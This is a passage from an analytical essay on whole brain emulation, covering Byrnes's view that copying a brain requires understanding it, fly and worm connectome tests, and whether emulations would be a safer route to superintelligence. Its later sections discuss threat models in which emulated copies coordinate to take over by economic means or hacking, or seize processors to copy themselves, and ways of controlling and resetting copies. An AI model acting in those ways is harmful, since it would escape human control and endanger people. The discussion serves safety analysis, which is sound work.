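The most detailed of Byrnes's eight examples concerns breastfeeding. While young animals suckle, oxytocin neurons in the mother's hypothalamus fire together in a burst every few minutes, and each burst sends a pulse of oxytocin into the blood that makes the milk flow. Neither synapses nor electrical junctions link these neurons, so even a perfect connectome would show no direct connections between them. The neuroscientist Gareth Leng and others wanted to know how the cells coordinate. In a 2008 computer model by Leng, the neurons release oxytocin and endocannabinoids (the body's own cannabis-like chemicals) from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals, and some of the signalling bypasses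 synapses.

The behavior of these cells is simple enough to describe in a sentence. Reproducing it from the properties of the cells took researchers about twenty years, even though they knew exactly what they were trying to reproduce and the neurons are unusually easy to reach.

Taste aversion is another example, and it shows that a neuron's response can depend on events hours earlier. An animal that eats something and feels sick a few hours later will avoid that taste in future. According to Byrnes, it does not learn this if the nausea comes within minutes or after several days. Adaikkan and Rosenblum found a likely mechanism in 2015, in neurons of the insular cortex. A new taste starts two molecular processes 15 to 30 minutes later, one of which winds down after about three hours and the other after about eight. Researchers who assumed that a neuron's response depends only on the last few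 seconds would be unable to make sense of data from these cells. Byrnes admits that nobody would mind an emulation that lacked taste aversions. He suspects that similar processes help people return to an idea they were considering three hours earlier, which an emulated scientist would need to do, but he could not find a study he half remembered on the subject.

Byrnes also worries about metabotropic receptors. Modellers can easily handle receptors that open a channel and immediately change the flow of ions into the neuron, but metabotropic receptors set off a chain of chemical reactions inside the cell. The chain may change how the cell's synapses learn, which genes the cell uses or how much of a signalling chemical it makes, and the effect can last for almost any length of time. To build a model from the bottom up, researchers would have to work out these chains by experiment in every kind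 of neuron that has such receptors.

Byrnes's example from crustaceans is the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of thirty-odd neurons that drives rhythmic movements of the gut. He takes it from the book *The Idea of the Brain* and notes that he has not checked it. Researchers have its connectome and have studied it for decades with electrodes and computer models, but Eve Marder's group still can't fully explain how even some small parts of it work. The same neuron can behave very differently in different animals.

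This last example supports Byrnes less well than the other three. Sandberg and Bostrom cite the same circuit as one of the few that modellers had already simulated in realistic detail by 2008. Both statements can be true, because people can reproduce a rhythm without being able to explain it. If they are, the circuit is a small piece of evidence that people could copy a brain without understanding it.

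Byrnes's other four examples are shorter:

- Some neurons in the thalamus connect in unusual ways.
- Nobody has reproduced all the behaviour of the worm *C. elegans*, although Byrnes says he knows little of the details.
- Neurons can store some information in the cell nucleus, through changes in which genes are active.
- Certain glia switch genes on and off in a daily rhythm that affects when an animal is active.

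He accepts that most human learning happens in and around synapses. He only doubts that modellers can leave everything else out and still get the right behaviour.

### Counting the parts

Someone who favours copying can reply that the brain reuses its parts. Let $N$ be the number of kinds of component that modellers must measure, such as types of neuron and synapse. Let $M$ be the number of functional parts that a reverse engineer must explain. Copying looks much easier if

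$$N \ll M$$

which would be the case if evolution had built a great variety of little machines from a small stock of components. Byrnes suspects that $N \approx M$. His evidence is a junction in the thalamus where three neurons meet instead of two, and where the dendrites of one of them send signals instead of receiving them. He expects many more such oddities. He also thinks $M$ is no more than a few thousand, because humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which must specify everything else in the body as well.

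The limit on genes applies to $N$ too, so the comparison does not show that copying is harder, but it does remove a reason to think copying is far easier. Copying also has an advantage, because technicians with automated equipment can measure many types of synapse in parallel, while explaining many circuits takes many separate ideas.

Sandberg and Bostrom disagreed with Byrnes less than their phrase "little need for whole-system understanding" suggests. They wrote that "brain emulation cannot be achieved without some functional understanding", because modellers need theories to decide which data are relevant and enough knowledge of the brain's overall activity to test a model of it. They also observed that finer models require less understanding, because physicists know the mechanics of molecules well, whereas the functions of whole brain areas are probably very complicated. But nobody could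 run a model of every molecule, which is the kind of copy that would require the least understanding.

### The rules of change

The examples about taste and receptors are part of the wider problem of understanding the brain's update rules. Researchers understand the fastest processes best. A neuron responds to its inputs within milliseconds, and a synapse may be slightly stronger or weaker for seconds afterwards. Lasting changes in strength take minutes to hours, and synapses appear and disappear over days and weeks.

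Most current brain models include the fast processes and freeze the slower ones. An emulation with frozen synapses might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form a lasting memory. It would also fail Sandberg and Bostrom's test for a generic human brain, which requires the full human capacity to learn.

To learn the slow rules by which a synapse's strength changes, over a day for example, researchers would need to see the same synapse many times in a living brain. But to see a synapse in enough detail, they have to preserve and slice the tissue, so they see each one only once. They can observe neurons repeatedly in a dish, but neurons there may not behave as they do in an animal.

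Small errors in these rules could have large effects. Sedatives such as benzodiazepines impair the formation of memories, some antidepressants change how people process emotions, and losing a night's sleep disrupts learning. But people who lose a large piece of brain to injury can often still think and speak. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might therefore start out coherent and recognisable, then gradually change, as a person can after months on a drug.

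One way to find the rules is to grow human neurons of a known type, stimulate them in a controlled way, wait, then preserve them and record their molecular state. Each measurement needs new cells. A measurement costs roughly $30 to $100, plus equipment, so the total cost depends almost entirely on how many measurements researchers need.

| Measurements | Microscopes for a one-year project | Approximate total cost |
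|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 1 | $5 million |
| 1 million | 60 | $100 million |
| 10 million | 600 | $0.5 billion to $1 billion |
| 100 million | 6,000 | $5 billion to $10 billion |

These are rough estimates from 2026, and nobody knows which row is right. Researchers have used a few hundred recordings to work out how one type of synapse responds to the timing of spikes, and a few thousand to model single chemical pathways. Nobody has tried to learn the complete rules for even one type of neuron. A million measurements might be enough if each type follows its own rules regardless of context, but 100 million might be too few if the rules depend heavily on context. Each batch of neurons also needs one to three months to mature, a delay that money can't remove.

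Researchers might have to do this work only once, because most differences between people probably lie in the wiring and not in the rules. Genetic differences would still require some further measurements.

### Filling the gaps with data

Where recordings of an animal exist, modellers can tune the numbers they haven't measured until the model matches the recordings. Zanichelli and colleagues include the animal's responses to disturbances among the things to match. But, as with the model of rat cortex, different settings can fit the same recordings, and Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* that more data alone does not remove this ambiguity. Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 versions of a fly vision model, and Liu (2026) notes in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* that two groups of these versions had nearly identical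 errors on the task, 5.297 and 5.316, but their T4c neurons preferred opposite directions of motion. At least one group was therefore doing the task differently from a fly, although all the versions shared its wiring. A participant in the dialogue about Dalrymple's plan feared this outcome, "endless parameter-fiddling" in which excellent fits hide bad models. Modellers of a human brain wouldn't have the recordings to fit.

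Kording and colleagues propose to learn how strong each synapse is and how excitable each neuron is from the brain's structure. Researchers would stimulate and record a piece of tissue, then scan the same piece with labels for many proteins. A machine-learning system trained on such pairs would predict these values, with a margin of error, from the scan alone. The training data would have to cover hundreds of types of synapse, but not whole brains. The trained system could then estimate the values for any scanned brain, including one that nobody had recorded.

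This is Sandberg and Bostrom's position turned into a research programme, and I think it is the best current answer to Byrnes. So far it is only a proposal, and the paired data do not exist. A scan cannot show the brain's chemical state at a given moment, so the system would have to treat that state as uncertain. The proposed tests include synaptic changes that last seconds but none that last hours, so they would not test the rules behind taste aversion or long-term memory.

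A commenter under Byrnes's post described a different plan, from a group at a 2023 workshop that called itself "Lo-Fi Uploading". The group agreed with Byrnes that rebuilding the brain from its cells would be far too complicated. Instead, they would record everything a mouse does in a laboratory full of cameras and sensors, and train an artificial neural network to control a simulated mouse in the same way. With enough of these digital twins, they could train a second network to predict a twin's weights from a scan of the corresponding mouse's brain. The commenter said this did not strictly require any neuroscience, though some would help in choosing the network's design.

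The digital twin would be a simulation, not an emulation, and it would lack whatever the recordings missed, including most of the mouse's memories. The scan could in principle supply what is missing, so the second network is the more promising half of the plan. But that network could learn to detect in a scan only the differences between brains that had shown up in the twins' behaviour.

Another objection applies to any use of machine learning to fill gaps in a brain model. Finding an algorithm that works is much easier than finding the one humans use, and training a system to be useful is easier than training it to be human. A brain model patched this way might match a person for thirty seconds, then become steadily less human as its artificial learning rules took over. The more gaps its makers filled this way, the less reason they would have to expect it to think and care as a human does.

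The objection is strong against a model trained to perform tasks, as the opposite T4c neurons illustrate, but much weaker against Kording's plan, which trains the system to predict measurements of real synapses and neurons. Prediction errors would still make the copy less accurate, but the training would not push it towards being useful at the expense of being human.

### A test in a worm or a fly

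The best experiment would teach an animal something, scan its brain and test whether the copy remembers it. A participant in the dialogue suggested doing this with worms, by checking whether the copy still knows the foraging patterns that the worm learnt before the scan. To test copying without understanding, the researchers would have to fix their whole method in advance, take every number from the scan or from measurements on separate components, and adjust nothing after seeing how the model behaved. The copy would have to show a memory that copies of untaught siblings lacked, and then learn something new over several simulated hours, about as quickly as a living animal does.

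Nobody has copied a brain without understanding it. The closest result so far is in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026), in which Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues ran the connectome of a female fly's brain and nerve cord (172,433 neurons) inside a simulated body. They kept every setting from Shiu's earlier fly model and trained nothing. In nine arenas with walls, the simulated fly reached 95% of 32 odour sources. When the team scrambled which neurons were connected but kept each neuron's number of connections, the fly reached 18%. When they replayed the leg commands with the senses off, it reached 2%.

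That is impressive for an untrained model, and it is better evidence for Sandberg and Bostrom than anything available in 2008. But Minnick and colleagues also set pass marks for 15 pathways whose role in the living fly is known, and when they ran the tests, only seven passed fully. One failure was the last link of the escape reflex. In the living fly an electrical junction helps carry that signal, but the connectome records only 13 chemical synapses. The reflex worked once the team added the electrical link by hand.

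Their learning experiment depended more on knowledge of function. The team weakened synapses in the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning about smells, whenever dopamine arrived there, and the simulated fly began to avoid an odour it had approached. They knew which synapses to change because earlier researchers had discovered where and how flies learn this. As scanned, the model activated 68% of the relevant neurons for any odour, compared with 5 to 10% in a living fly. Its learning became specific to one odour only after the team cut the output of one class of cells to 15%, a figure they chose because they knew how a living fly's brain behaves. The rule that turned brain activity into steps also used the known role of certain neurons in approach and avoidance.

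Liu shows that such comparisons can easily mislead. Modellers often adjust the unmeasured numbers until the real wiring works, then use the same numbers for the scrambled wiring, which puts it at a disadvantage. In Liu's model of the mushroom body, one part of the real wiring scored 0.09 higher than a shuffled version on a memory test, even when Liu tuned each version separately. When Liu allowed only numbers consistent with measurements from living flies, the real wiring scored 0.09 lower. The result depended on the share of active cells that belonged to one subtype. Imaging suggests about 44%, and at that share the model with the real wiring did not learn at all, which suggests a fault in the model. Other findings held under all three procedures, including that keeping the dopamine signals for reward and punishment separate always helped. A fair version of the memory test would therefore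 tune the scrambled copies in the same way as the real one, use only numbers consistent with biological measurements, and check that the model still works with them.

The fly is the better animal for testing learning, because biologists know so much about its mushroom body that they could tell quickly whether the copy learns as a fly does. The worm is cheaper, so researchers could scan many trained and untrained individuals. Kording and colleagues name the worm as an early test of their plan, along with the retina, and say that if the method fails in the retina, the programme fails. Dalrymple suggested practising on organoids, small pieces of lab-grown human brain tissue that researchers can film while alive and then slice. But an organoid has no behaviour, so researchers could compare only its activity.

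If a copied fly remembered its training and went on learning, without correction by anyone who knew what its circuits were for, Byrnes would be wrong about flies. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the scan might have missed an important protein. Sandberg and Bostrom's approach would still be viable if more measurements of single cells and synapses revealed the fault, but Byrnes would be right if researchers could find it only by asking what the circuit was for.

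## Whether brain-inspired software would arrive before a brain copy

Soares put his forecast into half a sentence. Written out, the argument behind it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can finish a working brain emulation without learning something about the brain's algorithms.
2. Turning one of those algorithms into useful software takes less understanding than copying a brain faithfully.
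3. What the emulation's builders learn will spread to people who build AI.
4. Therefore, someone will build very capable software from those algorithms before anyone finishes the emulation.

The conclusion also depends on timing. If writing the software took twenty years and finishing the emulation took only two, the emulation would still arrive first.

The fly and worm models moderately support the claim that copying a brain requires some understanding of it, since even the untrained fly connectome needed corrections from people who knew what its circuits were for. The other two premises concern software and the people who write it, so brain models alone can't settle them.

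### Complicated mechanisms with simple functions

Byrnes (2020), in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, distinguishes how a brain circuit works from what it does for the animal. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can.) He thinks the workings may often be too tangled to explain. For example, he compares them to a circuit of 37 logic gates that Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary search to design in 1996. The circuit did a job that seems impossible with so few parts. It used some transistors as something other than switches, picked up stray electrical coupling, and behaved differently on nominally identical chips. Neurons have many more side effects than transistors, and evolution may have found a use for any of them.

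What a circuit does is usually much easier to state. Researchers still can't fully explain how the crustacean stomatogastric ganglion produces its rhythm, but a programmer who needs a rhythm can write

$$y(t) = \sin(2\pi f t)$$

with any frequency $f$, which takes one line of Python. Byrnes has since made the same point about computers. He says that the fastest modern machine could not run the 1972 video game Pong in real time by simulating every transistor of the original, although a program that plays Pong is short.

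He argues that if a circuit does something useful, people can work out what it does and why that helps, then write ordinary code that does the same. Brains help animals by exploiting regularities in their surroundings, so he expects an explanation in those terms to exist. He is most confident about the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which he regards as one fairly uniform learning machine. It finds patterns, builds a model that predicts what comes next, and uses the model to choose actions that bring rewards. He is much less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus, where he thinks the inborn instincts are. If an instinct helped our ancestors in 500 kinds of situation and harmed them in another 499, evolution would have kept it, but nobody would ever find a tidy reason for it.

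Byrnes therefore expects the key principles of human intelligence to be easier to understand than those of a microscopic worm with 100 neurons, a conclusion he admits is weird. Engineers know roughly what they want from human intelligence, such as conversation and invention, but nobody has a list of everything a worm's neurons do, and some of their functions may matter only once every five generations. Brain-inspired software can leave out whatever its makers don't need, but an emulation of a person has to include the instincts too.

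The rhythm example makes the task look easier than it is. One line of code can produce a rhythm because one line is enough to describe it, but "invent new technology" is a goal with no description of how to reach it. Byrnes calls his belief that researchers already vaguely understand the cortex a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling", and he knows that many neuroscientists expect the work to take centuries. He thinks they mean explaining every calculation in the brain and how its cells carry it out, and he agrees that this could take centuries.

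But Soares's argument depends only on which would arrive first, and the case for brain-inspired software is convincing. Emulation requires reproducing the brain's own mechanism at some level of detail, while a programmer can use any mechanism that works. The software can also be much less energy-efficient than a brain. One reader replied to Byrnes that AI would need brain-like chips to compete with people on energy. Byrnes answered that a computer could use about 10,000 times as much energy as a brain before its electricity cost as much as a minimum-wage worker. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so that would be 200 kilowatts, or $20 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

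### Whether the knowledge would spread

The alignment researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen opposes emulation research because AI developers could use its partial results. In *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, he argues that any project would have to produce partial emulations before a whole human brain, such as an accurate long-term model of one neuron or a working piece of cortex, along with the tools to make more. AI developers could then train those pieces to be useful with ordinary machine learning. For example, while the emulation team moved on from mice to humans, someone else could enlarge the emulated mouse cortex many times over and train that. The result might be powerful, but it would not be a copy of anyone, so it would lack the human character that makes emulation attractive.

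Benson-Tilsen's version of the argument doesn't require anyone to understand the brain. A team that could copy a whole human brain without understanding it could have copied a piece of cortex some time earlier, and a developer could train that piece without understanding it either. If this is right, software could still come first even if Byrnes is wrong about the need for reverse engineering.

Researchers would spend decades scanning larger and larger brains, and money and curiosity would both give them strong reasons to use the expensive data before they had scanned a whole human brain. The company Flourish already has $500 million, and one of its neuroscientists says it wants to find the brain's core algorithm by collecting data at several scales. *The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft* (Pinheiro, 2026) reports that within weeks hobbyist programmers had put versions of the fly's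 nervous system into trading bots, fighting games and web browsers.

That shows how fast a brain model can spread, but not that it improves AI. Mineault examined similar projects and found that training often produced the results their makers credited to the wiring.

A commenter under Benson-Tilsen's post objected that AI companies are improving their models without any trouble, so leaked brain research would make little difference. Benson-Tilsen replied that people want an emulation because it could do something decisive that the companies' AI cannot. If so, some of that ability must have existed in a computer before the emulation was finished, and the companies would want it. This reply holds only while trained networks lack something important that brains have. Once they lack nothing important, the leaks stop mattering, but software will already have arrived before the brain copy.

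The same commenter pointed out that developers can read every number inside a trained network, but this hasn't given them a theory of intelligence. A complete brain scan might be just as uninformative. Byrnes says in the discussion that a snapshot of someone's cortex could at best reveal what the person knows, whereas AI developers would gain most from learning how people work out something new.

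### How a copy could still come first

An emulation might arrive first if researchers finished the slow physical work of mapping a human brain before anyone understood its algorithms. Byrnes thinks this is possible because a map of the cortex mostly records what one brain has learned, much like the weights of a trained network, and shows little about how it learned. Mapping would therefore help emulation more than brain-inspired software.

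But he supports it mainly because connectomes could help researchers understand the instinct circuits, including those behind compassion, which he would like AI developers to be able to imitate. He counts a few thousand distinct groups of neurons in the part of the brain that contains these circuits, and says researchers carefully characterise about ten a year. At that rate, the work would take centuries.

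In 2023 Byrnes suggested that if a complete human connectome were already on a hard drive when someone worked out the brain's algorithms, emulations and brain-inspired software might arrive at nearly the same time. With very good secrecy and some luck, emulations might even arrive a few years earlier. But he saw several ways this could fail. The best way to run the algorithms on a chip might differ from the way neurons run them, and the person's memories would then have to be translated into a new format, perhaps with losses. Software developers could also fill gaps in their knowledge with artificial components, while an emulation's builders would have to wait for the real ones.

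The map may also come too late. In 2023 Byrnes thought it reasonable to hope for human connectomes in the 2030s. More recently he has spoken of a bare-bones one around 2040, or 2050 or later if funding is short or technical problems arise.

A secret project to copy a brain could keep its discoveries from AI developers for a while, but it would be hard to hide. Even if engineers combined today's fastest light microscopes with the best expansion methods, scanning one human brain in a year would take roughly 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers. The microscope parts alone would cost about $1 billion to $2 billion. Some of the workers would leave and take their knowledge with them, and competitors would benefit just from hearing that a difficult step was possible. Secrecy also wouldn't slow down developers who don't use brain research.

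A worldwide halt to other AI development would give emulation more time. One commenter on Benson-Tilsen's post thinks that funding emulation would be the safest thing to do after such a ban. Benson-Tilsen disagrees, since he considers emulation research a form of AGI research that would keep producing new algorithms for anyone willing to break the rules. The ban would also have to last a long time. If it had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, its chance of surviving for twenty years would be

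$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

The forecasts would probably move earlier if governments and companies spent as much on this small field as they now spend on AI, which is hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

### Comparing the forecasts

On optimistic assumptions, Schons expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and the first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Both dates depend on someone first emulating a brain of under a million neurons, such as a fly's. Schons adds that the costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse emulation could take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer.

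AI might speed this up, but Schons doubts that the gains would multiply across dozens of steps that depend on one another. Much of the work is handling tissue, and its speed depends on chemistry. Below are rough estimates of how long the work would take if superintelligent AI already existed and did all the design and analysis.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Grow neurons, measure their update rules and check the results | 3 to 12 months |
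| Scan a mouse brain, emulate it and test the emulation | 2 to 4 months |
| Scan and reconstruct a human brain | 2 to 4 months |

Each step depends on the one before, so together they take 7 to 20 months. That assumes billions of dollars' worth of equipment, and a cautious team would add time by testing the method on monkeys first. Even with superintelligent AI, a human emulation would therefore probably take about another year.

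Forecasts for human-level AI vary more. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed them for the research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Prediction markets and models based on computing power centre on the 2030s, and some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years. In the latest large survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey a year before.

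The survey's 2047 and Schons's "late 2040s" are about the same date, but Schons's is optimistic and the survey's was quickly getting earlier. The two dates are also for different achievements. A human emulation would not be a superintelligence unless somebody made it much faster or smarter than the person it copied. By one rough calculation, a detailed emulation would need about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and could run at most about five times as fast as a living brain.

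The pace of progress also makes it unlikely that brain-inspired software and a brain copy would arrive at the same time. Sarma and colleagues found that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI. The estimated wait on the forecasting site Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about five. Too few of these forecasts have come due for anyone to check how accurate the methods are.

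Saad (2025) considers progress towards detailed emulations of the human brain modest compared with the impressive progress of the leading AI companies, and thinks such emulations may not be feasible for decades.

Eon Systems' simulated fly from March 2026 walked, groomed and drank from a bowl in a virtual sandbox. The company plans to emulate a mouse next and eventually a human, according to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*.

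### The route that software took

Soares's forecast could still fail, since nobody has built a superintelligence yet, but software is so far ahead of brain copying that failure is hard to imagine. Developers got this far by training networks on enormous amounts of data, whereas Soares expected people to work out the brain's algorithms and write them into programs.

Neuroscience gave AI the idea of the artificial neuron and has contributed less and less since then. Convolutional networks, which recognise images, are the strongest example of its influence, because researchers based them loosely on the visual system. Even these apply the same weights at every position in the image, which real neurons almost certainly don't do. Richard Sutton developed temporal-difference learning, in which a system learns from errors in its own predictions of reward, from behavioural psychology and the mathematics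 of planning. It is sometimes cited as another borrowing from the brain, but Wolfram Schultz's work on dopamine neurons did not show that brains do something similar until 1997, nearly a decade later. Most recent improvements, such as better training recipes and more careful selection of data, did not come from neuroscience.

Events have therefore barely tested the argument's premises. Software pulled ahead of emulation even though nobody had learned the brain's core algorithms and so could not have leaked them. For the forecast to be right, some kind of software only had to improve faster than emulation, a much weaker condition than the one Soares gave.

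Brain-inspired AI could still overtake trained networks. In 2023 Byrnes expected language models to stop improving before they could transform the world, and thought that cortex-like algorithms would eventually replace them. He said that if he was wrong, language models would reach AGI so soon that no other research programme would matter.

How the software is developed matters for Soares's other reason, that a highly reliable system must contain components built for safety and transparency. People who reverse-engineered an algorithm from the brain would know what it was for before they ran it, whereas developers who train a network have to find that out afterwards, if they can.

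## Whether a brain copy would be a safer superintelligence

The first superintelligence will probably be designed software, but some people close to MIRI once hoped it would be a brain copy, because they thought it would be safer to begin with a human mind than with a new kind of mind. Salamon's *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* mentions an informal poll at a 2009 workshop, where the vast majority of participants believed that emulation would make the arrival of AGI safer. If they were right, the path MIRI chose to study is more likely but less safe.

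### Starting from human values

The main argument for emulation is that the copy already has human goals, whereas developers of new software have to give it goals and may get them wrong. In May 2023, thirty researchers met near Oxford to discuss whether faster work on emulation could reduce the danger from AI, since many people had come to expect AGI sooner. The meeting's report, Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), describes emulation as a way to make software that is aligned with humans "simply by being based directly on human brains".

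The researcher Carl Shulman and Salamon had worked out a fuller version years earlier. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on their joint work, Salamon starts from the range of goals that a mind could have. Values differ even among animals, and those of possible machines differ far more. Most ways of changing the world on a large scale would kill people, so it is hard to design a powerful AI whose goals are compatible with our survival. An emulation is a "relatively known quantity" by comparison. Salamon also shows a picture of marching soldiers as a reminder that human values have their own drawbacks.

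Because human minds are familiar, a brain-copying project could prepare before the technology existed. Psychologists could help choose whom to copy, and economists could design institutions that gave the copies good reasons to behave well. Once a copy was running, its makers could restart it repeatedly from the same saved state, test it in different situations, and give it only the roles in which it had proved dependable.

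Speed is the other attraction. Salamon imagines an arms race in which the leader is four years ahead, as the United States was with the atomic bomb. If the leader's emulations ran a thousand times faster than a person, they would have

$$4 \text{ years} \times 1{,}000 = 4{,}000 \text{ years}$$

of thinking time in which to work on safety. They could also watch over AI systems that think too fast for living people to follow. Salamon expects speed to change how they do research as well. To a researcher who thinks a thousand times faster, the same computer seems a thousand times slower, so experiments that need a lot of computing become tedious and working out the theory becomes relatively cheap. That should favour AI that its makers understand over AI that they get by brute force.

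Some of these advantages apply to any program. For example, developers can also restart a trained network from a saved state, run many copies of it and test it repeatedly. Only an emulation would start out human, which would let people draw on their long experience with one another.

### A second transition

Nick Bostrom raised the main objection in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes from March 2015, summarises the chapter as saying that a world that gets emulations first may still have to go through the arrival of AI later. Salamon agrees that emulation "is not a stable state". If human researchers can design AGI, emulated ones can design it faster, so the emulation era must end in either AGI or a permanent halt to AGI research.

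People would then face two dangerous changes and not one. Suppose that going straight to AI carries a risk $q$ of catastrophe. On the other path, let $p_1$ be the risk when emulations arrive and $p_2$ the risk when AI follows. Emulation first is safer only if

$$(1-p_1)(1-p_2) > 1-q$$

As a made-up example, if $q$ is 20% and $p_1$ is 5%, then $p_2$ has to be below about 16%. The emulations would have to cut the risk from AI by about a fifth to offset the danger of their arrival.

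Bostrom thought that developing brain emulations first might make the second transition, from emulations to designed AI, safer. That transition should be less explosive, because the new AI would enter a world that already had many fast digital minds. Controlling AI is probably easier when the controllers are closer to it in ability. The group that led in emulation could also have a long enough lead to develop AI with little interference from rivals. Bostrom concluded that emulation probably lowers the risk of the first transition, but that the overall effect is unclear once the second is included.

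He also doubted that emulations would make the first transition slower, which some people had counted as a benefit. A slower transition would give people more time to respond, but it would also make several rival powers more likely to emerge, which he considered bad. He thought promoting emulation made most sense for someone who expects emulations and AI to arrive at about the same time and doubts that people can solve the problem of controlling AI by themselves. Emulations and AI no longer look likely to arrive at about the same time.

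A permanent ban on every other kind of AGI would remove the second transition. Byrnes lists legalising emulations and banning the rest as one thing people could do "in principle". But the ban would have to start before emulations existed. One rough estimate from 2026 gives a 10% chance that emulations would offer a safety benefit nobody could get more easily another way, and a 10% chance that world politics would then permit a halt to AI development, for a combined chance of 1%. These figures are guesses, but the case for emulation requires both conditions to hold.

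Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, thought the transition to brain emulation would be safer if it came earlier, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. This conflicts with Salamon's argument about lead time, which assumes plenty of fast hardware. Slow hardware would deprive a careful leader of thousands of years to think, but it would also keep a careless leader from having that time to do damage.

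Eckersley and Sandberg also suggested, less confidently, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because the first population of emulations would then be larger. Size might matter because, as Salamon worried, many copies of one person could coordinate easily and perhaps take over, by economic means or by hacking.

Eckersley and Sandberg were also concerned about computer security. If owners can keep control of their processors, emulation looks comparatively safe, and open research would make it safer. If processors are easy to steal, a brain copy could seize them to run more copies of itself, and openness might make matters worse. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively expected that computers could be secure, so they favoured open research. The same argument would lead a reader who doubts this to oppose it.

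### Copies that are not quite the person

The argument so far assumes an accurate copy, but the first copies may not be accurate. Bostrom wrote in The Conversation that before emulation was accurate enough to preserve someone's beliefs, desires and personality, it would probably produce "a distorted human-ish mind". Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, worried that early emulations might resemble brain-damaged amnesiacs whom their makers had gradually altered to perform better. A company or state that waited for something more trustworthy could lose an enormous advantage to one that did not.

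This worry depends on whether an emulation could do useful work with less accuracy than it needs to preserve human values. Bostrom thought it might. If so, there would be a period when emulations were commercially useful but not yet accurate enough to trust, and competition would push people to use them anyway. Shulman proposed shortening this period by having the untrusted emulations help build better ones under human supervision, though he noted that the supervisors would slow the work down.

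Byrnes describes one way a copy could be intelligent but lack what made the person safe. If researchers understood the cortex before they understood the circuits behind human instincts, they could produce an emulation as intelligent as the original but with the wrong drives, which would remove most of the reason for copying a human. He wonders whether they could run such a copy for a minute or so, before it became deranged, and ask it what felt wrong.

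Slightly wrong update rules could also change the copy's personality over time. Tiny details may matter, since a change to a single amino acid in one enzyme, COMT, makes people think differently. Nobody knows how many such details a scan would have to capture. If the copy missed too many, it might be like someone who is permanently drunk.

How accurate is accurate enough? Yudkowsky (2016), in *Faithful simulation*, defines an adequate simulation by its use. Let $D$ be the real process, such as a person thinking, and $S_D$ a faster simulation of it. The simulation is adequate if using it gives nearly the same expected value as using the real thing:

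$$\left| \, \mathbb{E}[V(S_D)] - \mathbb{E}[V(D)] \, \right| \le \varepsilon$$

Here $V$ is the value of whatever the process is for, and $\varepsilon$ is the loss its users will accept. On this definition, whether a copy is adequate depends on what it is for. A copy that is good enough for an afternoon's conversation may be useless for ten years of research on which everyone's safety depends.

Testing for slow changes would also take time, because a copy running at five times human speed needs more than ten weeks to live through a year. Scanning destroys the brain, so the testers would have no original to compare the copy with. They could look for signs of madness or cruelty, but they could not tell whether a change of opinion came from an error in the copy or would have happened to the person anyway.

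### People who modify the copies

To make a superintelligence from a copy of a person, someone would have to speed it up, combine many copies or change the brain.

Salamon says that a brain looks like "spaghetti code", the programmer's term for code so tangled that nobody can safely edit one part at a time. But evolution improved brains without understanding them, and people could do the same by making many copies of a brain, changing each one at random, keeping those that did best on intelligence tests, and repeating the process. The tests would not measure kindness, so nothing would stop the copies' values from changing. Most random changes to a brain are harmful, so the process would also create a great many damaged people.

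This approach might still work if the developers went slowly. Slightly smarter copies could use the time between rounds to find a safer way of choosing the next ones, or could stop there and design a safe AI instead. Everyone with the technology would have to hold back. The outcome would also depend on who the copies were. The first people to volunteer for a scan that kills them would be unusually willing to take risks, and those who then agreed to experiments on thousands of their own copies would not be horrified by the idea, so the copies might not be cautious.

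Markets would also affect which brains are copied. At the 2023 workshop, Hanson predicted that most emulations would be copies of the most productive people, working long hours for subsistence wages. Salamon expects owners to save a copy at a moment of peak productivity and restore that version whenever the running copy begins to feel differently. A dictator could use the same method to keep subjects' goals fixed.

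All this makes an emulation easier to control, but it would also be a terrible way to treat a person. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that acceptable AI development has to avoid both building unaligned systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration. These aims conflict most plainly in emulations, because there is more reason to think that a copy of a person can suffer than that any other program can. Salamon conceded that moral objections might rule out the strictest controls. Without those controls, a project loses much of the advantage of being able to test and reset copies.

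### What one emulation would cost to run

The plan to have many fast copies do safety research also depends on their price. The rough estimate of 20,000 H100 chips for one emulation assumes a detailed model in which every neuron has five compartments and synapses keep changing as they do when a person learns. At $2 per chip-hour, if the emulation runs $s$ times as fast as a person, an hour of its thinking costs

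$$\frac{20{,}000 \times \$2}{s} = \frac{\$40{,}000}{s}$$

An hour of the emulation's work costs $40,000 at human speed and $8,000 at five times human speed. A senior skilled worker costs about $200 an hour, so the emulation is 40 to 200 times as expensive as hiring someone like the person it copies.

The number of chips depends almost entirely on memory. With learning included, each of the brain's 170 trillion synapses needs about 32 bytes, which adds up to more than 5 petabytes. Storing some of the numbers less precisely brings this down to about 3.5 petabytes. Leaving out many of the weakest synapses could reduce it to about 2, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes:

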